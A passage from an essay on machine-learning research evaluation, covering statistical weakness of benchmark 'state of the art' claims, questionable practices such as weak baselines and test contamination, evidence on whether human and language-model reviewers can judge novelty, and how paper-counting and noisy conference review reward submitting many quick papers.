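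Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how well different rules tell a better method from an equal one. Under one rule, researchers run each method once and declare a winner if the gap is at least as large as a typical published gain. This rule gave false positives in about 10% of cases where there was no improvement, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. They prefer to run both methods repeatedly on different splits of the data and count how often each one wins. With a threshold of 75% wins and a test for chance, false positives fell to about 5% and misses to about 30%.

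In this simulation, noise hid good methods more often than it let worthless ones through. Critics mostly worry about the second error, but the first deserves more attention than it usually gets. Better evidence also takes more computing time. For one set of 100 repetitions, tuning the method afresh each time took 1,070 hours of computing, while tuning it once and varying everything else took 21. The faster procedure still worked reasonably well, so a small laboratory can do a fair comparison, though not an ideal one.

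### How often reported gains stand up

More recent measurements are no more reassuring. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. The papers dealt with classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, or segmentation, such as outlining the tumour. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

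Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's top method was really no better than its runner-up.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

The typical gain was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classification paper would need a test set at least eight times larger than the median to support a gain of that size. Segmentation papers did better despite their small test sets because every pixel in an image provides some information about performance.

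These figures do not mean that 86% of the claims were false, because even at a 30% chance of error, the new method is more likely to be better than not. Christodoulou and colleagues lacked the image-by-image results needed for a paired comparison, so they used other datasets to estimate how much the methods agreed. Their conclusions held across a range of estimates. Medical test sets are small, and claims tested on tens of thousands of ordinary photographs should be more reliable. But the error probabilities leave out differences between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added them to the same kind of calculation, and the probability of false claims rose drastically.

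Another source of luck is the choice of benchmark. Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, gave this problem its name, arguing that a method's apparent superiority may depend on which tasks people happen to test it on. The most recent measurement is by Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, who notes that at major AI conferences often more than 30% of papers mention the state of the art in their abstracts. Oh took the top models on ten public leaderboards, up to 20 from each, and compared every possible pair. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

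- **Size.** Its average lead had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- **Consistency.** It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability.** Its lead had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

Between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test.

| Leaderboard | Tasks or datasets | Pairs failing at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% |
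| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena Binary (data in tables) | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), average error | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, average squared error | 72 | 75% |

The last two rows cover the same forecasting models on the same datasets. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones, so a single odd dataset can decide the ranking. More tasks do not necessarily help. When Oh cut the exam benchmark from 57 subjects to as few as seven, the failure rate barely changed. The failure rate on that benchmark was highest among the ten best models, where people claim records.

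Oh's tests are strict, because a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of them. A model that loses narrowly on most tasks but wins heavily on a few does have the better average, and Oh accepts that an engineer may reasonably choose it. So up to three-quarters of these comparisons support less than readers may take "state of the art" to mean, but this is a weaker finding than showing that the leads were due to chance.

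### Winning without a better method

Statistics can correct for chance but not for an unfair comparison. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 ways researchers can inflate results, many of them possible by accident. They do not estimate how common most of these are or claim that most reported performance is spurious.

Weak baselines are perhaps the easiest flaw to introduce by accident. Authors spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning the baseline, then report the difference in scores as an improvement. Leech and colleagues cite a finding that, among papers claiming machine learning outperforms standard numerical methods at solving certain physics equations, 79% used a weak baseline. Bouthillier and colleagues point to recommender systems and two other areas where more careful comparisons overturned published conclusions.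 In principle, authors should tune their own method and the baselines equally, but equal tuning is hard to define when one method has three settings and the other has thirty.

The leaked bird photographs were an obvious case of contamination, the influence of test data on a program's development. Subtler cases occur when test questions are among the billions of web pages a language model trains on, or when one model trains on the output of another that was exposed to the test. Leech and colleagues report that about 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 have near-duplicates in its training data, and that removing contaminated problems from a programming benchmark lowered one model's score by 25.9% and another's by 57.1%.

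Authors can also choose the benchmark, the part of it they report or the evaluation program after seeing the results. The language model Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on the same exam questions with one evaluation program than with two others, because of very small differences in how the programs formatted the questions. Authors can also train with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and keep the one that scores best. Leech and colleagues mention a spurious gain of 1.82% from picking the best of 10,000 seeds.

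A laboratory with more computing power can do all of this on a larger scale, even with honest intentions. It can train for longer, try more settings, and let the finished program use more computation on each answer. When Google launched its Gemini model, it compared Gemini's mathematics score, based on a majority vote over 32 attempts, with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote. Unless a paper compares methods using equal computing power, a reader cannot tell how much of a gain comes from the idea and how much from the extra computation.

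A preference for novelty would still leave authors tempted to mislead. One practice on the list is the "superfluous cog", a component that does not improve performance and that authors include so they can call the method new. A careful experiment that removes the component and measures the score again would expose it, so benchmarks can also be used to catch false claims of novelty.

### Records when companies have the strongest models

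In the ImageNet years, a record usually came with a paper that explained how to reproduce it. Koch and Peterson say that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3 in 2020, as it began to sell them. They say universities' role in setting records has been unclear since. Leech and colleagues observe that companies often keep their training data secret because of competition and copyright lawsuits. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. In one collection of 63 commercial AI services, more than 60% showed substantial changes in performance over time.

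A score from such a model can help a customer decide what to buy, but it is poor evidence for any particular idea, because outsiders cannot separate the effects of design, data and computing. Rankings have also become less dependable. Hardt's essay compares language models to students, some of whom have prepared more than others for an exam, so a worse model may rank first because it trained on more material resembling the test. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test, but outsiders can do that only if the company lets them train its model.

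General-purpose models are also scored on many tests, and combining the scores into one ranking raises the same difficulties as combining votes in an election. On some popular benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest. People may no longer be able to mark the answers of the most capable models reliably, and using another model as the judge offers limited help. When the judge is no better than the model it assesses, the best statistical correction for its bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

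A published record is most informative when the comparison behind it is narrow. Suppose a company's general-purpose model identifies 95% of the student's bird photographs, after training on data that nobody outside the company has seen. The student's 91.8% is no longer the best result on the benchmark, but it could still be good evidence for the new method if the student trained both recognisers on the same photographs with the same amount of computing, repeated the runs and published the individual answers. Other researchers could check the comparison and use the idea in larger systems. If a reviewer insisted that the student beat the company's 95%, the student would probably need far more data and computing, however good the idea was.

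## Whether reviewers can recognise a good new idea

If a small benchmark gain is weak evidence for a method, a conference could ask its reviewers to look for new ideas instead. That helps only if reviewers can tell whether an idea is new and whether it is good. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly outside machine learning, with mixed results. Reviewers seem to judge novelty more favourably in a finished study than in a proposal, which is a problem for anyone who wants conferences to publish ideas that do not work yet.

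### What counts as new

No measure of novelty is as simple as the percentage of birds identified correctly. In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) reviewed 37 publications and found no generally recognised method that works across disciplines, except peer review. One weakness of peer review is that reviewers know different things, so they find different things new. Some other measures are based on new elements, and others on new combinations of familiar elements. A few treat novelty as surprise, so the same paper can be novel to one reader and not to another.

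The large studies described below all measure novelty by counting combinations, because a program can do that for a million papers. The program checks how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, or each pair of its subject keywords, appeared together in earlier work. Papers with rare pairs count as novel.

This measure can understate or overstate novelty. In the invented bird example, the recogniser built on a different principle might cite the same journals as other papers and count as conventional. An ordinary recogniser applied to birds in medieval manuscripts would cite art historians and count as highly novel. Some of these errors probably average out over a large sample, but the measure can't settle an argument about one submission. It would probably work poorly in machine learning, because papers in the field mostly cite a handful of conferences.

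### Proposals that have no results yet

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. The school recruited 142 accomplished scientists, who each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

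Novel proposals received lower scores. With the author's publication record, the topic and features such as length held constant, the most novel proposal would be expected to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. This estimate is based on 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because Boudreau and colleagues had full records only for those authors. A little more novelty raised the score among the least novel proposals, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

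The random draw determined who read each proposal but not how novel it was, so this result doesn't prove that reviewers are biased against new ideas. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may have been less promising on average, but they favour bias as the explanation, partly because of how the scores were spread. If novel proposals were riskier, we might expect evaluators to disagree about them more than about safe ones, but they didn't. They consistently gave novel proposals lower scores, so a larger panel would not have helped.

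The random draw does support a second finding, that evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away, presumably because specialists notice more faults. Conferences try to give papers to specialists, who may judge more precisely but will also find more to object to.

### Finished papers

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found the opposite at 49 journals (*Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical-science journals). They analysed 27,323 manuscripts and measured each one's novelty by the most unusual pairs of journals in its reference list. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

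The journals also favoured conventional papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured conventionality by the typical pair of journals in a paper's reference list, and the most conventional fifth of papers had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth. A paper can score high on both novelty and conventionality if it draws mostly on familiar sources and adds a few surprising ones, and such papers generally did best. *Cell* was an exception, as its editors preferred less conventional work when deciding what to send out for review.

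Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers showed no strong preference, except at the physics journals, where they leaned towards novel papers. Among papers that reviewers had liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel fifth, and 18.1 points more often at *Cell*. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that *Cell* may be a rare case in which the people judging a paper have enough time and expertise to understand an unfamiliar idea. A machine-learning area chair has a similar role to an editor, but handles many papers at once alongside other work.

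Reviewers at these journals disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, which matches the result of the grant experiment. Rogers and Augenstein had worried that majority voting would lead to the rejection of unusual papers because reviewers would disagree about them. Neither study supports that worry, though neither covered machine learning.

Missing data weaken this result. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they could include a rejected manuscript only if they found it published elsewhere. They could not trace 46% of the papers that *Cell* rejected, compared with 5% of those it accepted. If the missing papers were the most novel ones and no other journal would publish them, the true preference for novelty would be smaller than measured and might disappear. As a partial check, they measured novelty in the original manuscripts of 2,778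 *Cell* submissions. These scores agreed fairly well with those of the published versions and still predicted acceptance.

If both findings are right, Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the difference with a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which reviewers are unbiased and like to be surprised. An idea can surprise them only if they expected it to be false. They turn down a proposal for such an idea because it gives them no reason to change their minds, but the results in a finished paper can persuade them.

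In machine learning, benchmark scores persuade sceptics fastest, as the history of neural networks showed. A conference that told reviewers to ignore performance would put them partly back in the position of the grant evaluators. Other results, such as a small demonstration or an analysis of where the method succeeds, could partly replace benchmark scores. Knowing that the recogniser gets 79% overall but does unusually well on birds in flight helps a reviewer more than a description of its principle would.

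### How long recognition takes

Readers may need years to see the value of even a published paper. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Their sample was 1,056,936 articles from 2001, in all disciplines. About 11% were novel in this sense, according to NBER's digest of the research, *Bias against Novelty in Science*.

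Wang and colleagues reported in a 2016 summary of their work that a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most cited 1% in its field and year than a comparable paper without novelty. Its odds of being cited by other big hits were 26% higher than those of an equally cited paper. But novel papers' citation counts varied more, and the papers typically appeared in journals with a lower Impact Factor (the average number of recent citations to a journal's papers) than expected. They were also less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, so a committee that counts citations after two or three could overlook the people whose work will matter most after ten years.

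The increase in odds is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so nearly all highly novel papers fail to become hits. The sample also includes only papers that a journal accepted. If reviewers held novel work to a higher standard, the novel papers they accepted would be unusually good, and their later success would be evidence of the reviewers' prejudice as much as of the value of novelty. The numbers would look the same if reviewers were fair and novel work was better.

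Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, but they do show that an unusual paper's early popularity is a poor guide to its eventual influence. Reviewers have to decide before they can observe any popularity.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

A more direct test is to have experts rate ideas, carry the ideas out, and have experts rate the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written 19 of them, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Experts had already scored all 43 in an earlier study, before any were carried out. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea on a topic they knew. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the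 method. 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then wrote 181 reviews of these papers.

The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments. The last two columns give the correlation between the two scores for the same idea.

| Quality rated | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
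| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas had been rated higher as written proposals but lost their lead once researchers carried them out. Even their novelty scores fell by about a point, although the experiments had not changed the methods. Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the experiments would succeed, and few commented on missing comparisons or the cost of running the method. Six AI ideas had also called for studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving out those six ideas does not change the conclusions.

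Correlations are better evidence than averages of whether experts can pick good ideas. Human ideas kept nearly the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but the ranking of individual ideas changed almost at random. Experts' guesses about how effective a human idea would be had a correlation of 0.02 with the effectiveness scores the ideas later received.

These correlations are imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Both sets of scores are also noisy, since reviewers disagree even about finished papers, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is easy to test and may be especially hard to predict. The experiment therefore gives no sign that experts have much foresight, though it does not prove that they have none.

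Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts an easier task: choosing which of two ideas from published papers had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs in natural language processing by majority vote. The vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached 60%. Experts often chose the worse idea because its mathematics was more complicated.

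With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They also spent only nine minutes on each pair, whereas a conference reviewer reads a whole paper and takes longer. Still, the outcomes were partly predictable. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same 45 right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585.

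Untrained models did no better than guessing in that study, but they have improved since. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds, then tested the changes and compared the results with the predictions of five current models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results, and it underestimated large effects. By a rough calculation, the change it ranked highest would on average give about 70% of the gain from the best one available.

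These were modest engineering changes to familiar kinds of program, and the models had access to the code. Bansal and colleagues had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which may have made the direction of the change easier to guess. A model that can predict the effect of adding a second classifier may be unable to predict the results of a principle that nobody has tried. But it might help a reviewer decide whether a surprising claim about a standard task is plausible.

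### Language models as judges of novelty

Conferences already use language models in reviewing, and might also use them to judge whether a paper is new, since the models are trained on far more text than any reviewer has read. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute Ai2, tested how far such judgements can be trusted.

Sternlicht and colleagues looked for ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers had agreed about their originality. The high-novelty group consisted of accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The low-novelty group was selected by the opposite criteria. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports 154 papers in the high-novelty group and 145 in the low-novelty group. The researchers also had an older language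 model generate 154 ideas, each in a single attempt and without access to the literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the high-novelty papers. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged the ideas from their abstracts, with the numerical results removed.

The wording of the question strongly affected the models' accuracy. In one version, the model read that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and had to identify which was which. In another, it had to pick the novel idea without any mention of reviewers. On pairs that matched a human idea with a generated one, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed the verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. When both ideas came from people, accuracy fell by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by about 21 for Claude Opus 4.6.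 A conference that tested one model on human papers would therefore learn little about another model, or about papers with machine-generated ideas.

Giving the judges related papers helped some models a little and misled others. One model first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, in agreement with the reviewers. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Human reviewers can make the same mistake, because almost any idea looks old once it is broken into parts. Allowing more reasoning had small, inconsistent effects. A newer model with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 at ten times the cost.

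The labels in this study, like the ICLR ratings that Liu and Zhai examined, may partly reflect a paper's general quality. But the judges' inconsistency doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite answers about the same pair can't both be right. All six main judges are older than today's strongest models, which may be more consistent.

Other studies also point to a bias. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that language models rate research questions written by language models as highly novel where human experts do not. Schopf and Färber (2026) report in *Is this Idea Novel?* that models rarely call an idea "not novel" and tend to find some originality even where there is none. When language models write full reviews, they focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do,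 according to work cited in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

People can do better, at least when the contrast is strong. Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs of human and generated ideas without knowing which was which. The best model had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time, taking about ten minutes per pair. However, only one person was tested, and comparing excellent papers with hasty machine-written suggestions is much easier than ranking the middle of a conference's submissions.

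### When most bold ideas are wrong

Even good judges will accept many bad ideas if good ones are rare. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, each with a bold, untested idea, and 5 of the ideas are right, meaning that somebody will eventually make them work better than existing methods. If reviewers accept 80% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones, they accept 4 right ideas and 19 wrong ones, so about 17% of the accepted ideas are right.

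In general, if a fraction *p* of the ideas is right, and reviewers pass a fraction *t* of the right ideas and *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted ideas that is right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 20 of the 100 ideas were right, the same reviewers would accept 16 right and 16 wrong ones. Half of the accepted ideas would then be right, although the reviewers had not improved. Bornmann and Daniel (2010) similarly argue in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* that the usefulness of a journal's peer review depends on how many submissions are suitable and how many the journal accepts. Using later citations as the measure of quality, they judged 78% of acceptances at one leading chemistry journal to be correct. A journal that mostly receives solid work can reach such a figure even if its reviewers would judge bold ideas badly.

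Whether a success rate of 17% is a failure depends on the payoff. Suppose the field loses 1 unit for each wrong idea the conference accepts, in the time people spend reading it and trying to use it, and neither gains nor loses from a rejected idea. The conference can reject all 100 papers, rely on its reviewers or accept everything.

| Value of one right idea | Reject all | Rely on reviewers | Accept all |
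|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0 | −7 | −80 |
| 10 units | 0 | +21 | −45 |
| 100 units | 0 | +381 | +405 |

Relying on reviewers is better than rejecting everything if the benefit of accepting a right idea is more than 19/4 = 4.75 times the harm of accepting a wrong one. If the benefit is more than 76 times the harm, the conference should accept all 100, because the benefit of the one right idea that reviewers would reject outweighs the combined harm of the 76 wrong ones they would reject.

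The threshold also depends on how well reviewers can tell right ideas from wrong ones. If they couldn't tell at all and passed 20% of all ideas, they would accept 1 right idea and 19 wrong ones, and a right idea would have to be worth 19 units. The experiments with unexecuted ideas suggest that an 80% to 20% split is optimistic when reviewers have no results to judge.

People who think new ideas deserve more room believe the payoff is large, and neural networks are a good example. Defenders of performance can answer that nobody counts the forgotten ideas that once looked just as bold. Neither side can measure the payoff in advance. Famous rejections don't settle the dispute either. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention that *Nature* turned down Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of physics, as "too removed from reality". In the invented example, the reviewers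 also reject one right idea, but they reject 76 wrong ones too, and histories would leave those out.

A conference can reduce the harm from a wrong idea more easily than it can raise the value of a right one. If authors report plainly that their method gets 79% and the old baseline 84%, few readers will waste a month on it by mistake. The damage is greater when authors hide the weakness or claim more than they have shown. Accepting a paper could also do harm because it might displace a dependable one. If each of the 23 papers displaced a modest result worth 1 unit, a right idea would have to be worth more than 10.5 units. Displacement may matter little when a conference has room to spare, as NeurIPS did in 2025, but reviewers' time is still scarce.

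### What a preference for novelty costs

A preference for novelty tempts authors to add an unnecessary component, which Leech and colleagues call a "superfluous cog". Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that peer review in machine learning already places a high value on technical novelty, and that authors respond with complicated models and impressive mathematics. Many papers introduce several changes at once without an ablation study, which removes one component at a time to see which ones matter. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain.

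Lipton and Steinhardt's most telling example concerns language modelling. A series of papers had credited their gains to new network designs. When later researchers tuned all the designs with equal care, a plain LSTM, a type of network little changed since 1997, performed best. The earlier gains had come from better tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning alone, but reviewers would have seen little novelty in a paper that offered only those details.

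Mathematics can serve the same purpose. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have had the same weakness, since they picked the more mathematical idea too often. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their paper for a workshop debate and support it with examples they chose, including faults in their own work, so it does not show how common these problems are.

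Defenders of novelty can reply that the trouble comes from equating a new idea with a new component. A reviewer who counted new findings as novel would welcome a paper showing that tuning explains the gains. Lipton and Steinhardt praise studies that taught the field something without a new algorithm, such as one showing that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool a neural network. Reviewers can also ask for an ablation study. This is a good reply, but it depends on reviewers having a broader idea of novelty than many now do.

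Replication, which means repeating earlier work to see whether it holds, is also likely to suffer. The careful repeat of published bird recognisers offers nothing new if it confirms the old ranking. In 2015 the editors of *Implementation Science*, a journal about putting medical research into practice, wrote that people often undervalue replication "in the dash for novelty", and they invited replications with a clear rationale. Favouring benchmark records would not help, since a repeat doesn't set a record either. Replication does better at venues that ask only for soundness or judge replications by a separate standard.

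A field that publishes more bold ideas also needs more replication. If 19 of 23 accepted ideas are wrong, researchers have to find out which 4 are right, and they need a reason to spend time on it. Rewarding only the original papers would leave the field with a growing number of untested ideas and few people checking them.

If only the first paper counts as new, researchers also have a reason to hurry. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where a public database records objective measures of each protein structure's quality. The structures that looked most promising beforehand attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition to publish first caused some of the drop in quality.

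This problem probably mainly affects ideas that everyone can see are promising. Someone working on a principle that most colleagues think hopeless has few rivals and can take more time. Leaderboards cause races too, so preferring performance would not prevent them. A venue can reduce the hurry by treating papers that appear within a few months of each other as equally new. It would then sometimes publish the same idea twice, which wastes some space but gives readers an independent check on the result.

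## How counting papers rewards volume

Counting papers affects almost every researcher, unlike the race to publish first, because an employer who counts acceptances gives a quick paper as much credit as a careful one. Whether researchers benefit from writing quick papers depends on how reliably reviewers can tell them from careful ones.

### Four quick papers or one careful one

Suppose the doctoral student from the bird example has a year to write either one careful paper with a 60% chance of acceptance or four quick ones with a 25% chance each. The careful paper yields 0.6 acceptances on average, and the quick ones yield 4 × 0.25 = 1. The quick papers are the better choice even if the student needs only one acceptance to graduate, because the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

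Submitting several quick papers instead of one careful one has an advantage because reviewing is noisy. Reviewers who never made mistakes would accept the careful paper if it deserved a place and reject quick papers that didn't. Noise lowers the careful paper's chance of acceptance and raises the chances of the quick ones. If the careful paper has a 60% chance, four quick papers yield more acceptances on average when each has more than a 15% chance.

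Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. If the decisions are independent, a paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 68% chance of getting into one of four. The table compares the student's two plans, assuming the student stops submitting a paper after an acceptance or a fourth rejection.

| | Four quick papers | One careful paper |
|---|---|---|
| Expected acceptances, one attempt per paper | 1.0 | 0.6 |
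| Expected acceptances, up to four attempts per paper | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| Expected submissions for committees to review, up to four attempts | 10.9 | 1.6 |

Resubmission increases the advantage of the quick papers from less than double to almost triple. Committees do much of the extra work, reviewing four submissions for each quick paper they accept and fewer than two for each careful one.

### How much depends on the committee

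NeurIPS has twice directly measured the noise in its peer review. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment in which Cortes and Lawrence, as program chairs, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021.

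| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Some of the disagreement was over close calls. If we count a borderline acceptance and a borderline rejection as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. But in 24 cases, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions. Being more selective would not have helped, since the 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on only three.

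The last row of the table tests the assumption of independent draws. If all papers had the same chance, each committee would have accepted about 23% of the papers the other rejected. The actual figure was only 14.9%, so rejected papers are weaker on average. The 68% figure is right for a paper that has a 25% chance each time. It is too high for an author who knows only that the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, because the paper may be one that no committee would take. On the 2021 figures, an average paper resubmitted unchanged would have at most a 52% chance of getting in within four attempts (1 − 0.773 × 0.851³). Revising it between attempts should improve the odds.

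Few authors seem to do this calculation. In a survey run alongside the 2021 experiment, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. Some of the volume may come from optimism rather than strategy.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores were cited more. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. In such a system, an author gains little from submitting a poor paper, but also little from improving one that is already decent. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, because committees that always make the same mistake would reject the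 same kind of paper every time. A bold idea that divides reviewers may benefit from another review by different people.

### Whether acceptance is becoming less informative

ICLR has never run a duplicate-review experiment, but it publishes its ratings. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) measured how much reviewers' first ratings of the same paper differed, relative to how much papers differed from one another. It then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating. A second set of reviewers would accept 56% of the papers accepted by the first set, given the noise, rating scale and number of reviews of ICLR 2023. For ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in late October 2026, they would accept 47%. Random selection would give 32%. A paper in the top tenth faced a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and a 25% risk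 in 2027.

Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause. But papers' scores moved closer together. The share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or just below the threshold. This would happen if more authors were writing middling papers, though reviewers may also have become reluctant to give high marks. Most of the drop in 2027 came from ICLR reducing the number of reviews per paper from nearly four to about three, and the number of levels on its rating scale from six to four. This left so few possible averages that about a fifth of the simulated papers tied exactly at the cutoff.

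The trend is less certain than the NeurIPS results, because the simulation leaves out everything that happens after the first ratings. Final ratings, which reviewers give after hearing from the authors, showed no trend in noise from 2018 to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that reviewers may be moving their ratings closer together without learning much about the paper, but only a duplicate-review experiment could settle that.

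### Treating acceptance as a measure of the researcher

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the essay *Throwback Thursday* in 2021, after a round of rejections, and published it almost five years later. Raffel (2026) sorts papers into the clearly bad, the clearly outstanding and a "messy middle" where acceptance is close to a coin flip. Outstanding papers are rare and slow to write, so a researcher who wants as many acceptances as possible does best to write many papers for the messy middle and resubmit each one until it gets in.

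Raffel describes a loop in which the extra submissions push reviewers towards shortcuts, such as requiring a record score. Decisions then become more random, which increases the advantage of submitting many papers. If he is right, counting papers is one cause of the preference for record scores.

A model in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments, roughly supports the coin-flip comparison. It gives a paper ranked in the top 0.5% a 98% chance of acceptance, one between the top 10% and the top 25% a 51% chance, and one from the bottom half a 5% chance. The rest of Raffel's account comes from experience. While serving on an admissions committee, he saw applicants who had published several papers before starting a doctorate, and at Google Brain, managers sent round congratulations on the number of papers accepted. He offers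 no data on how many researchers deliberately choose volume.

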